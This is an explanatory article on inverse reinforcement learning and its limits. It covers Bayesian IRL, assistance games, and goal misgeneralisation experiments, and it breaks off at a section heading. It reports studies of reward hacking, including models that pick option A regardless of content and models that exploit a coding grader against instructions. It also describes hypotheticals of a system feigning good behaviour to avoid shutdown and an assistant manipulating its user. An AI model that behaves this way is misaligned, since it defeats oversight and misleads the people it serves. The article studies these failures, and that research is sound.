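# Limits of inverse reinforcement learning: goal misgeneralisation and human intentions that change over time

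## What inverse reinforcement learning does, and the two objections to it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. An IRL algorithm takes a record of a person's behaviour and returns a reward function, which gives a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, according to how good it is for that person. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998 and later became the best-known advocate of using IRL to align AI systems, which means getting them to act as people intend.

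There are two common objections to that use. One is that an AI system trained on a correct reward function may still pursue a different goal in situations it did not encounter in training. The other is that people have no fixed reward function to find, because their intentions depend on what has happened to them so far. Each objection applies to a particular step of the method.

### From a reward to behaviour

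A woman drives to work every morning. The *state* is everything at a given moment that affects what happens next: where she is, what time it is and how heavy the traffic is. Her *actions* are to turn left, turn right or drive on. *Transitions* are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and her action. For example, joining the ring road at eight might lead to a jam three times in ten. The *reward* might be −1 for each minute on the road and +20 for arriving before nine. A *policy* is a rule that selects an action in every state. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 20 three steps ahead is worth 20 × 0.9³, or about 14.6, now.

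Computer scientists call this package a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how she got there. This assumption matters for the second objection.

The value of a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards that it collects:

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

A related quantity, Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches, largely by trial and error, for a policy with a high value.

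Writing a reward function by hand is harder than it looks. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a crowded motorway. A designer might give +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to its neighbour's and −1 for one that increases the difference. But a good merge also requires keeping a safe distance behind one car and not cutting in front of the next, and the designer has to balance each added reward against the others. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a higher-stakes example of recommendation systems that succeed in maximising engagement and so promote polarising or addictive content. A better optimiser does not help, because the fault is in the goal the designers chose.

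### From behaviour to a reward

IRL turns the problem round. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In Arora and Doshi's formal version, the algorithm receives the states, actions and transitions of a Markov decision process with the reward missing, together with recorded sequences of states and actions, and has to find the reward that best explains them. When the purpose is to build an AI system, the whole procedure has four steps:

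1. Demonstrations: somebody records what a demonstrator does in which states, for example a driver's position along with the signals to the wheel and brakes.
2. Behavioural model: the researcher assumes some link between a reward and the behaviour it would produce, such as "she always takes the best action".
3. Inferred reward: the algorithm searches for the reward under which that model makes the recorded behaviour likely.
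4. Trained agent: an AI system learns a policy by reinforcement learning on the inferred reward.

An early success used all four steps. Researchers recorded an expert flying a remote-controlled helicopter, inferred a reward function representing the pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight, and used reinforcement learning with it to train a real helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

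Russell's reason for inferring a reward instead of copying the pilot directly, as Arora and Doshi report it, was that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. If roadworks close the ring road, a copied policy of driving along it is useless, but the commuter's dislike of long drives is as good a guide as before. Most of the method's appeal for alignment rests on this argument, because an AI system will meet situations that no demonstrator showed it.

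Even identifying a person's actions can involve hidden assumptions. In a post for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans point out that a video or a history book isn't divided into states and actions, so another model has to identify the actions. They imagine footage of a pilot who hits back by reflex when attacked. Whether the blow is an action that reveals his values depends on his mental processes, which the footage doesn't record.

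### Boltzmann choice

Strict optimality is the simplest behavioural model, and it fits people badly, since one careless turn contradicts it. The usual replacement is Boltzmann choice, in which the demonstrator takes better actions more often but not always:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her behaviour approaches the optimal policy.

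Suppose that two routes, A and B, lead to the commuter's office, and that this single choice is all there is to model, so that Q is just the reward of each route. Over many mornings she takes A 80 per cent of the time. Dividing one probability by the other removes the sum:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β · (R(A) − R(B))).

The left side is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so β · (R(A) − R(B)) = ln 4. With β = 1, the inferred reward is about 1.39 higher for route A than for route B. With β = 2, the difference would be 0.69. Her behaviour determines only the product of β and this difference, so the researcher has to get β from another source.

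The choice of model matters even more than the choice of β. If we assume the person always takes the best route (strict optimality), they would take B on one morning in five only if B were exactly as good as A. We would then infer a reward difference of zero from the same mornings.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) says that most IRL algorithms model the demonstrator using strict optimality, Boltzmann choice or causal entropy maximisation. The third model adds a bonus for randomness, with weight α, to the reward that the demonstrator maximises. For a single choice, it gives the same probabilities as Boltzmann choice with β = 1/α. Over a sequence of choices, the two models give different probabilities because the third includes the bonus for later choices in the value of earlier ones.

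With a handful of observations it makes more sense to spread belief over several rewards than to name one. Bayesian IRL does this by multiplying a prior probability for each candidate reward by the probability of each recorded action under that reward:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) · P(a₁ | s₁, R) · P(a₂ | s₂, R) · …

Suppose the record shows route A on eight mornings and route B on two, and the reward difference is equally likely beforehand to be 0, ln 4 or 3. With β = 1, the posterior probabilities are 10.6, 72.8 and 16.6 per cent respectively. The arithmetic is easy here because there is only one choice. In a realistic environment, the algorithm has to solve a reinforcement-learning problem for every candidate reward to work out how the demonstrator would have behaved. As Hadfield-Menell notes, many IRL methods are designed to limit this computation.

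More data would reduce uncertainty about the difference between A and B, but it would not identify a single reward function, because many fit any given behaviour equally well. If the behaviour is assumed to be exactly optimal, these include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action optimal. Ng and Russell already treated this ambiguity as a key issue.

### Imitating someone and finding out what they want

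How much a wrong reward matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of IRL. In imitation, the reward helps the agent behave like the demonstrator and need not match the demonstrator's real intentions. In the other use, the researcher wants the reward itself, to learn what the demonstrator prefers.

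In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm finds a policy that performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes driven and lateness. Then the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of how much of each feature the policy accumulates. If the agent accumulates as much of every feature as the expert does, the two policies have equal value whatever the weights are.

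The argument holds for the task the expert demonstrated. It does not extend to choices the expert never faced, which are common in AI alignment. Steinhardt and Evans observe that a software agent would never perform most of the actions people perform in videos and books, and that even within one task, using 1930s driving to improve a self-driving car is hard. An AI system that is to serve people in unfamiliar conditions needs to know what they want. Learning this is the second use, and both objections apply to it.

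### Assistance games and language models

In ordinary IRL, the demonstrator behaves as if nobody were watching, and the agent acts afterwards. An assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, puts the two in the same environment. As Hadfield-Menell defines it, a human and a robot share the objective of maximising the human's utility. A parameter θ determines the reward. Only the human observes θ, but the robot can learn about it by observing what the human does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses this set-up, and both players know the starting distribution over states and values of θ.

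Unlike in IRL, the human has a reason to teach. The commuter might take a route that is slightly worse for her today because the robot can learn more about her preferences from it. The robot also now acts while it is still uncertain, so it has a reason to wait, ask or accept correction. In the basic version, θ is static, as it is in IRL.

Developers of language models use a close relative of IRL when they train a model on human comparisons. Raters see two responses and pick the better one, the developers fit a reward model to those choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a decision process whose reward is missing. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part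 of one), and the transition appends that token to the text. Only the reward has to come from data about people. The usual behavioural model for a comparison is again Boltzmann choice, so if raters prefer one response to another 80 per cent of the time, the fitted scores differ by ln 4, as with the two routes.

So the structure has two stages, first learning a reward and then training an agent on it, and both objections can be raised against it. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, are exceptions because they use the comparisons directly in the formula that trains the language model, without building a separate reward model (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*).

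Their own method keeps both stages but learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons. A simple classifier learns to tell expert responses from the model's own, using eight features such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that a response came from the expert. They started from a small model already fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations. After reinforcement learning on the inferred reward, it won 85.8 per cent of its untied comparisons with the original model, against 79.0 per cent for fine-tuning alone. Another language model judged the comparisons, and the demonstrations were also written by a language model, GPT-5.1. The experiment is therefore evidence that an inferred reward helps with imitation, but it does not test whether the reward captures what any person wants.

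### The two objections

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland raised the first objection in a 2022 overview of technical alignment research. Discussing Russell's programme of assistance games, Larsen wrote that the hard part is getting a deep-learning system to "try" to maximise the human's reward at all. He called the approach a wrong-way reduction, meaning that it replaces the problem with one at least as hard. He made the same point about a related proposal, writing that a correct account of human goals does not by itself let anyone train a deep-learning system to accomplish them.

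The objection applies even if the first three steps have gone perfectly and the inferred reward is exactly what the demonstrator wants. The fourth step can still produce an agent that doesn't pursue this reward in new situations. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network towards whatever behaviour scored well in training. Suppose a car learns to drive in a town where the quickest route always follows the blue signs. "Take the quickest route" and "follow the blue signs" earn identical scores there, so no reward function, however accurate, could favour one over the other during training. In the next town, the two rules give different routes, and the car may follow the signs. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation, and they have produced it in experiments.

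The objection depends on how the agent is built. Larsen allowed that assistance games might make sense outside deep learning, but he put the chance that deep learning would scale to artificial general intelligence at about 95 per cent; Lifland put it above 80. In the discussion under their overview, one commenter objected that if an agent plans by consulting a reward function directly, it seems fair to say that it optimises reward. Another replied that such agents usually consult a learned estimate of future reward, and offered AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, as a likely example. The estimate might converge on the true reward with enough experience, but the second commenter doubted that it would in a changing world that is too large to explore and where some actions cannot be undone. The disagreement seems to be about whether an agent can evaluate plans without a learned substitute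 for the reward. If it can, an explicit planner with the inferred reward built in would escape much of the objection.

The second objection comes from Alex Flint, an independent researcher, who was writing about a seminar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group at Berkeley. The speaker, Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher at Brown University, described the ways people tell machines what they want, from programming through hand-written rewards to IRL. Flint thought that Littman's talk, and as far as he could tell assistance games too, was based on the assumption that the human has a fixed intention to communicate.

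Flint's counterexamples come from engineering. In one, someone builds a wind monitor for paragliders. The prototypes blow over, so he strengthens the frame. Then he learns that paragliders care about how much the wind varies as well as its current speed, so he changes the display. Finally he realises that he would rather keep the device as a hobby than build a company around it. Flint thinks each prototype changed what the builder intended, and finds it a stretch to say that the builder had a single intention all along and was merely struggling to express it.

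The objection is that human intentions are not a fixed function from states to values, because they depend on history. It applies to both the behavioural model and the form of the inferred reward. Bayesian IRL assumes a fixed function by using the same R in every factor of its formula. A product does not depend on the order of its factors, so eight mornings on route A and two on route B give the same posterior in any order. The commuter may be wavering, or she may have taken A for eight days, tried B on the ninth, found that it runs along the river, and decided never to take A again. In both cases, the inferred difference in reward peaks at ln 4 in favour of A. In the second case, an agent that uses this reward to drive her to work tomorrow will take the wrong road.

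This objection contains two claims. The first is that a person's reward changes over time. The second is that what she wants even at a single moment may depend on earlier events that a description of the present state leaves out, such as a promise to collect a colleague. Flint's examples mostly support the first. A defender of IRL could reply to both by looking for a higher-level goal that stays constant, or by including more in the state. Flint anticipated the first of these replies. He considered whether "make money" or "grow the company" was the constant goal behind his shifting plans at work, and reported that this was not his experience. His report shows that one engineer's experience can conflict with the idea of a fixed goal, but it doesn't rule out that such a goal exists.

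A commenter on the post accepted that an AI system should know that intentions can change, but doubted Flint's proposal that it should therefore aim at something beyond them. Flint's criticism can hold even if one rejects the proposal.

Neither objection implies the other. An agent could learn the wrong goal from a person's reward even if that person's wishes never change. It could also pursue its reward faithfully after the person's wishes have changed.

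### What IRL researchers claim

The technical literature makes modest claims for IRL. Arora and Doshi say that the learned reward may not match the true one. Steinhardt and Evans call IRL a promising route to learning human values and devote the rest of their post to its pitfalls. Skalse and Abate (2022) say that no behavioural model of people will ever be completely free of error, except perhaps in narrow domains, and conclude that anyone using IRL to learn preferences needs to know how much error the method tolerates.

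Accounts for a general audience have made bolder claims. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark described the hope that an AI system could observe many people in many situations and eventually build an accurate model of all our preferences. In a November 2018 article, Russell described machines whose objective is to optimise for human preferences while being explicitly uncertain what those preferences are. He said that a machine that solves this formal problem is guaranteed to be beneficial.

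Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at CHAI, objected to the impression this leaves. When another researcher wrote that IRL as people typically describe it feels nearly complete, Shah answered that he did not think so and did not expect anyone who had spent a year at CHAI to think so. He said he had written a sequence of posts partly to tell people that the plan was not to run IRL and obtain the one true utility function: "we aren't even investigating that plan". A commenter then quoted Russell's article and asked whether it described exactly that plan. Shah agreed that it sounded that way but did not believe it was Russell's actual plan. He said the important difference was the machine's uncertainty.

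Shah's denial answers the crudest version of the criticism, which assumes a machine that infers a reward once and maximises it from then on, but it is less effective against the two objections. The model includes uncertainty about the reward, but a deep-learning system still has to learn to act on that uncertainty, and Larsen and Lifland doubt that this will happen by default. On Flint's objection, the researcher whom Shah was answering remarked that to be uncertain about a utility function is "to believe there is one correct one". The basic assistance game fits that description, since the robot does not know the human's θ but θ stays the same throughout. Hadfield-Menell relaxes this setup in a later chapter, where the human does not know at first which of several options is best and has to find out by trying them.

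## How an agent trained on the right reward can learn the wrong goal

Even if IRL returns exactly the right reward, reinforcement learning does not place that reward function inside the agent. When two goals earn the same reward in training, as "take the quickest route" and "follow the blue signs" did, which one the agent learns depends on the *inductive biases* of its network and learning algorithm, which make some goals easier to learn than others, and partly on chance.

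### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right. Only the coin brings a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on as many different ones as it needs.

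Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the coin, which is at the end of the level in 98 per cent of training levels and somewhere else in the other 2 per cent. An agent that always goes to the coin scores 1 on average. An agent that always goes to the end, and misses coins elsewhere, scores 0.98. In practice, developers stop training when the score is close enough to the best possible. If they stop within 0.05 of it, they may have either agent. In levels where the coin is never at the end, the first agent still scores 1, but the second scores 0.

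*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the total for each level lies between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest average loss at which training can stop, and let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the unintended goal, called a proxy, can reduce the agent's reward. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training may stop with this agent. In the coin example, α is 0.02 and ε is 0.05. If the coin has moved in nine out of ten levels after deployment, the same agent loses about 0.9 on average.

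The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left inductive biases out of their model, and those biases determine which of the acceptable agents training produces, so the likelihood has to be estimated from experiments.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments on goal misgeneralisation, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent trying to get the coin and one trying to reach the end would earn identical scores. Then they put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

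They also trained several agents, moving the coin in a different share of training levels for each. Moving it in just 2 per cent of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test, and moving it more often helped further. So the agent in the worked example, which still runs to the end after training with the coin moved in 2 per cent of levels, is possible but not typical in this game.

Success rates can mislead here, because an agent heading for the end of the level collects some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, repeated the training with the coin always at the end. When the coin was then moved, the trained agent collected it in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small advantage may come only from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and it carried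 on to the right after passing it.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a maze game in which a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. Together with the CoinRun result, this suggests that a few training levels in which the intended goal and the learned one clearly diverge help more than many in which they diverge slightly, although the comparison is between two different games.

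In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is a mistake only if the designers wanted it to reach lines rather than yellow things. A complete reward function would specify which they wanted, but every training level fit both goals.

An agent can learn a proxy even if it does not match the true goal perfectly in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game where keys open chests and only opened chests earn reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. The researchers suggest that agents tend to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal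 or that give feedback more often, as keys do here.

These agents had two parts, an *actor* that selects actions and a *critic* that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the two learned different wrong goals. The critic gave high values to images from the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So the actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "reach the wall". This matters for the disagreement over agents that plan using a learned estimate of future reward. The critic was trained with a correct reward function, but a planner relying on its estimate would still have headed for the wall.

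### Telling a wrong goal from a loss of skill

An agent that falls into a pit whenever the scenery changes has also failed in a new situation, but it isn't pursuing anything. Langosco and colleagues reserve the term goal misgeneralisation for agents that keep their skills and use them for something else. Their formal test compares two explanations of a recorded path τ through the new environment:

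p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over candidate reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over goalless rules d, such as "turn left at a wall"

η(R) is the prior probability of a candidate reward R. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it collects little reward and, on average, the first number exceeds the second. The posterior probability of each candidate reward is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R), so computing it is Bayesian IRL with the trained agent as the demonstrator.

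The researchers tried the test on constructed paths in a small grid. It gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a path that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.07 to one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The computation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify how low a reward must be to count as low.

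Langosco and colleagues also relate the failure to a known problem in IRL. A demonstrator's behaviour can be optimal under two reward functions that would call for different behaviour in other situations. Similarly, an agent's training can be compatible with two goals that diverge in other situations. The ambiguity can therefore arise both when the researcher infers a reward from behaviour and when the agent learns from that reward, and perfect IRL would remove it only from the first step.

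### Wider examples

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that covers any learning system. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well, and its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already achieves that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent only with a different one. The model need not represent a goal internally.

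"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting apples in a grid where monsters attacked it, and that could pick up shields for protection. The agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even after destroying the monsters. It had never received a reward for picking up a shield, so in principle it had the information to tell the two goals apart, but in short episodes preferring shields reduced its reward too little for training to correct the preference. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly as intended.

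In a second grid world, the agent kept learning throughout, and the change came from its own improvement. It earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While it was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct, and no later learning could bring them back.

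In an example that involved no reward, researchers showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before evaluating an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" and then answered correctly.

The researchers had arranged all of these cases, but they found another in an existing system, a simulated agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot often showed it the way. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. It kept following the bot even though it received its past rewards as an input and so could observe that it was losing points at every sphere.

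This evidence shows that the failure happens in deep-learning systems, but Shah and colleagues say that examples designed to show the failure give little information about how often it happens. They wanted someone to measure what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause problems when they vary later.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use the sequence of goals an agent trained on to predict what it would pursue in new environments.

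The researchers trained agents to find a coloured shape in small mazes. The reward was +1 for reaching the shape and −0.1 for every other step. They first trained twelve agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy for each of eight red or black shapes, which added 96 agents for a total of 108 in the main analysis. To test the agents, they placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some in a colour or shape that no agent had trained on, and ran each agent for 100 episodes with each pair.

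An agent trained on a single goal encounters that goal in only 23 of the 276 pairs of objects. In the other 253, the training reward does not favour either object. Most of the experiment therefore measures how a learned goal generalises to objects the reward did not cover, which is a broader subject than failure to pursue a correct reward.

The agents' choices were orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, assuming Boltzmann choice between objects. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they predicted the more frequent choice correctly in 89.73 per cent of cases, across a larger set of about 300 agents, some of which had trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze. This figure measures how consistent each agent's preferences were, since the scores came from the agent's own choices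 and not from its training history.

Training history clearly affected those preferences. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

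Brown and Young's *latent policy gradient* method reproduces these effects with a small simulation of training. It represents each agent by ten numbers, w, where the real network has 4.8 million. An object's value is

v = φ · Sw,

where φ lists the object's features and S is a matrix, fitted to the data, that sets how easily each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. When the only alternative is to reach nothing, the agent reaches the goal with probability σ(v) = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). For each training stage, the method adjusts w by gradient ascent on

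J = σ(v) + τ · h(σ(v)),

where h is an entropy term that rewards some randomness and τ is its weight. The gradient reaches zero when v = 1/τ. The next stage then starts from the values of w that the previous one left behind.

A simplified case shows why early goals persist. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and do not affect one another, every value starts at zero, and τ = 1. Each stage then raises the value of its goal to 1, dividing the increase equally between colour and shape. Training on a red diamond gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to diamonds. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training on one in the second stage adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to crosses.

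| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The agent in the third row values a red diamond at 1.25 and a red cross at 1. It prefers its old goal to the new one, although the reward in the second stage was correct and the agent learned to reach the red cross. (In the fitted model crosses gain value much more easily than diamonds, so the real agents' numbers differ.)

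Using one set of 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, the method predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of cases, or 79.03 per cent when the researchers left out the possibility that the agent would reach neither object. A version given only the last training goal was right in 77.28 and 71.69 per cent of cases, so the earlier training history clearly helps. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well as the full method, at 87.10 and 78.58 per cent. A model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages far better than chance.

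Brown and Young used one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. But if early goals also persist in other settings, that matters for anyone who trains an agent on an inferred reward. Developers of language models start reinforcement learning with a network that has already learned from a great deal of text and usually from demonstrations, and a correct reward in the last stage may leave some of that earlier learning in place.

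### Language models with a correct reward

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) adapted the coin example to language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. The reward was right about every answer, but a model could also earn it every time by always choosing A. A control group trained on the same questions with the options shuffled. Both groups then took a test of 135 new questions, also with shuffled options.

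Many of the smaller models learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent of the test right, while its control chose A 33 per cent of the time and got 67 per cent right. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems under the same reward. One likely reason is that a model that solves two thirds of the problems earns more by always choosing A, while one that solves nearly all of them has little to gain. Yet Llama 3.1-8B also did much worse than its control, with 31 per cent correct against 82, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine which models are susceptible.

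Some models clearly kept the skill. When a trained Qwen2.5-3B was asked how much more one juice box cost than another, it worked out the correct answer of 2 dollars, which was option D, but then selected A. A second language model, used as a judge, found this mismatch between reasoning and choice in 66 per cent of the trained model's test answers. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, found it in 19 per cent. These cases fit Shah and colleagues' definition well, because the reasoning is direct evidence that the model could have done the intended task.

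The preference for option A extended beyond mathematics. On 50 questions from other subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 77 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for the control. The researchers also gave it a choice between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84 per cent of samples when that was option A, and in none when it was option B. This was a single prompt, but the swap shows that the model was following the letter and not the content. A further 200 steps of training on shuffled questions removed the preference in some models. Others returned to normal on mathematics but still favoured A on other subjects, so a developer who retested only on mathematics would have missed the problem.

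ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, report a case that does not even need a change of environment. *Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. They trained a model on outcomes with perfect labels and it still became more inclined to hack, in some cases on tasks drawn from the same distribution. Their technique was a form of context distillation, which trains a model to reproduce without a prompt the responses that it gave with one. Half of the reasoning traces in the training data mentioned a test case, and *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* counts 32 per cent that stated an intention to pass the tests. A plausible explanation is that the labels were right about the final answers while the model also learned from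 the reasoning that led to them.

### When nobody can say whether the reward was right

Langosco and colleagues use a simple test to distinguish a faulty reward from a wrongly learned goal. Bad behaviour scores well on the reward if the reward is faulty, and badly if the agent has learned the wrong goal. The test is easy to apply to CoinRun, where a missed coin is known to earn nothing, but much harder to apply to a language model trained on human judgements.

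Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained from human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps the training questions were mostly innocent, so that a model aiming only to give informative answers would have been rated as highly as one with the intended goal. But the raters were told to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model was doing what it had been rewarded for. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues did not decide which explanation was right.

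According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), nobody observes the true objective of a large model, and training uses a stand-in built from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks. A researcher who sees a bad answer therefore often cannot run the comparison that separates the two failures. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* considers an intermediate case, in which a perfect reward signal is too expensive to use throughout training. Developers would train a reward model on that signal, and the agent could exploit the model's errors on unfamiliar inputs. The fault would be in the learned reward, even though the original signal was flawless.

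Both failures can also occur in one model. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a language model trained on coding tasks learned that an empty definition could earn full marks. The faulty reward explains why it exploited the grader in 49.8 per cent of cases under the instructions used in training. But it also exploited the grader in 53.6 per cent of cases under instructions that explicitly prohibited this, because of how it generalised from its training.

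### Whether this is an objection to IRL

None of these experiments used IRL. Programmers wrote the rewards for the coin, the apples and the mazes by hand, the reward for the mathematics problems came from an answer key, and InstructGPT learned from human ratings. Goal misgeneralisation can occur with any of these, so it is no reason to prefer a hand-written reward or human feedback to a reward inferred by IRL.

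Goal misgeneralisation weakens Russell's argument that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does, because a trained agent takes a policy with it into the new situation. When roadworks close the ring road, someone has to retrain the agent on the changed roads or build one that plans with the reward directly. Otherwise the agent may keep trying to use the ring road even though the inferred reward still applies.

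IRL tries to infer what people want, but an agent that knows this can still pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. It might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever she prefers. When the pandemic comes, the assistant may know that Alice now prefers video calls, and use its knowledge of her to persuade her to meet in a restaurant anyway.

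A defender of IRL can reply that the method was only meant to supply the objective used in training. Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the ideal one that the designers have in mind, the one that they actually use to build the system, and the one that best describes what the system does. IRL tries to bring the second closer to the first. Bringing the third closer to the second needs different methods, so on this view IRL should not be rejected for failing to do it. Shah and colleagues recommend starting with a good scoring function before trying to prevent goal misgeneralisation.

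The experiments only partly support Larsen's complaint that IRL leaves the hard part undone. Moving a few coins or lengthening the episodes was enough to change what the agents learned, which does not look hard. But in each case the researchers already knew which feature to vary. A developer training Alice's assistant in 2019 would have had to think of a pandemic, and there are always many other conditions that happen to stay constant during training. Shah and colleagues also describe a more troubling hypothetical, in which a capable system has an unintended goal but behaves well in training because it expects its developers to shut it down otherwise. It would score the same in training as a system with the intended goal, whatever reward the developers used. None of the experiments here produced such a system.

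The two jobs also overlap more than either side suggests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose, as a remedy, training the agent on levels where it does much worse than it could, and they assume that the reward is reliable in those levels. In the coin example, moving the coin helps only if the agent is still rewarded for reaching it. A developer who wants to correct an agent's goal in unusual situations therefore needs a reward that is right in those situations, where demonstrations are scarcest.

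## How the inferred reward itself can be wrong in new situations

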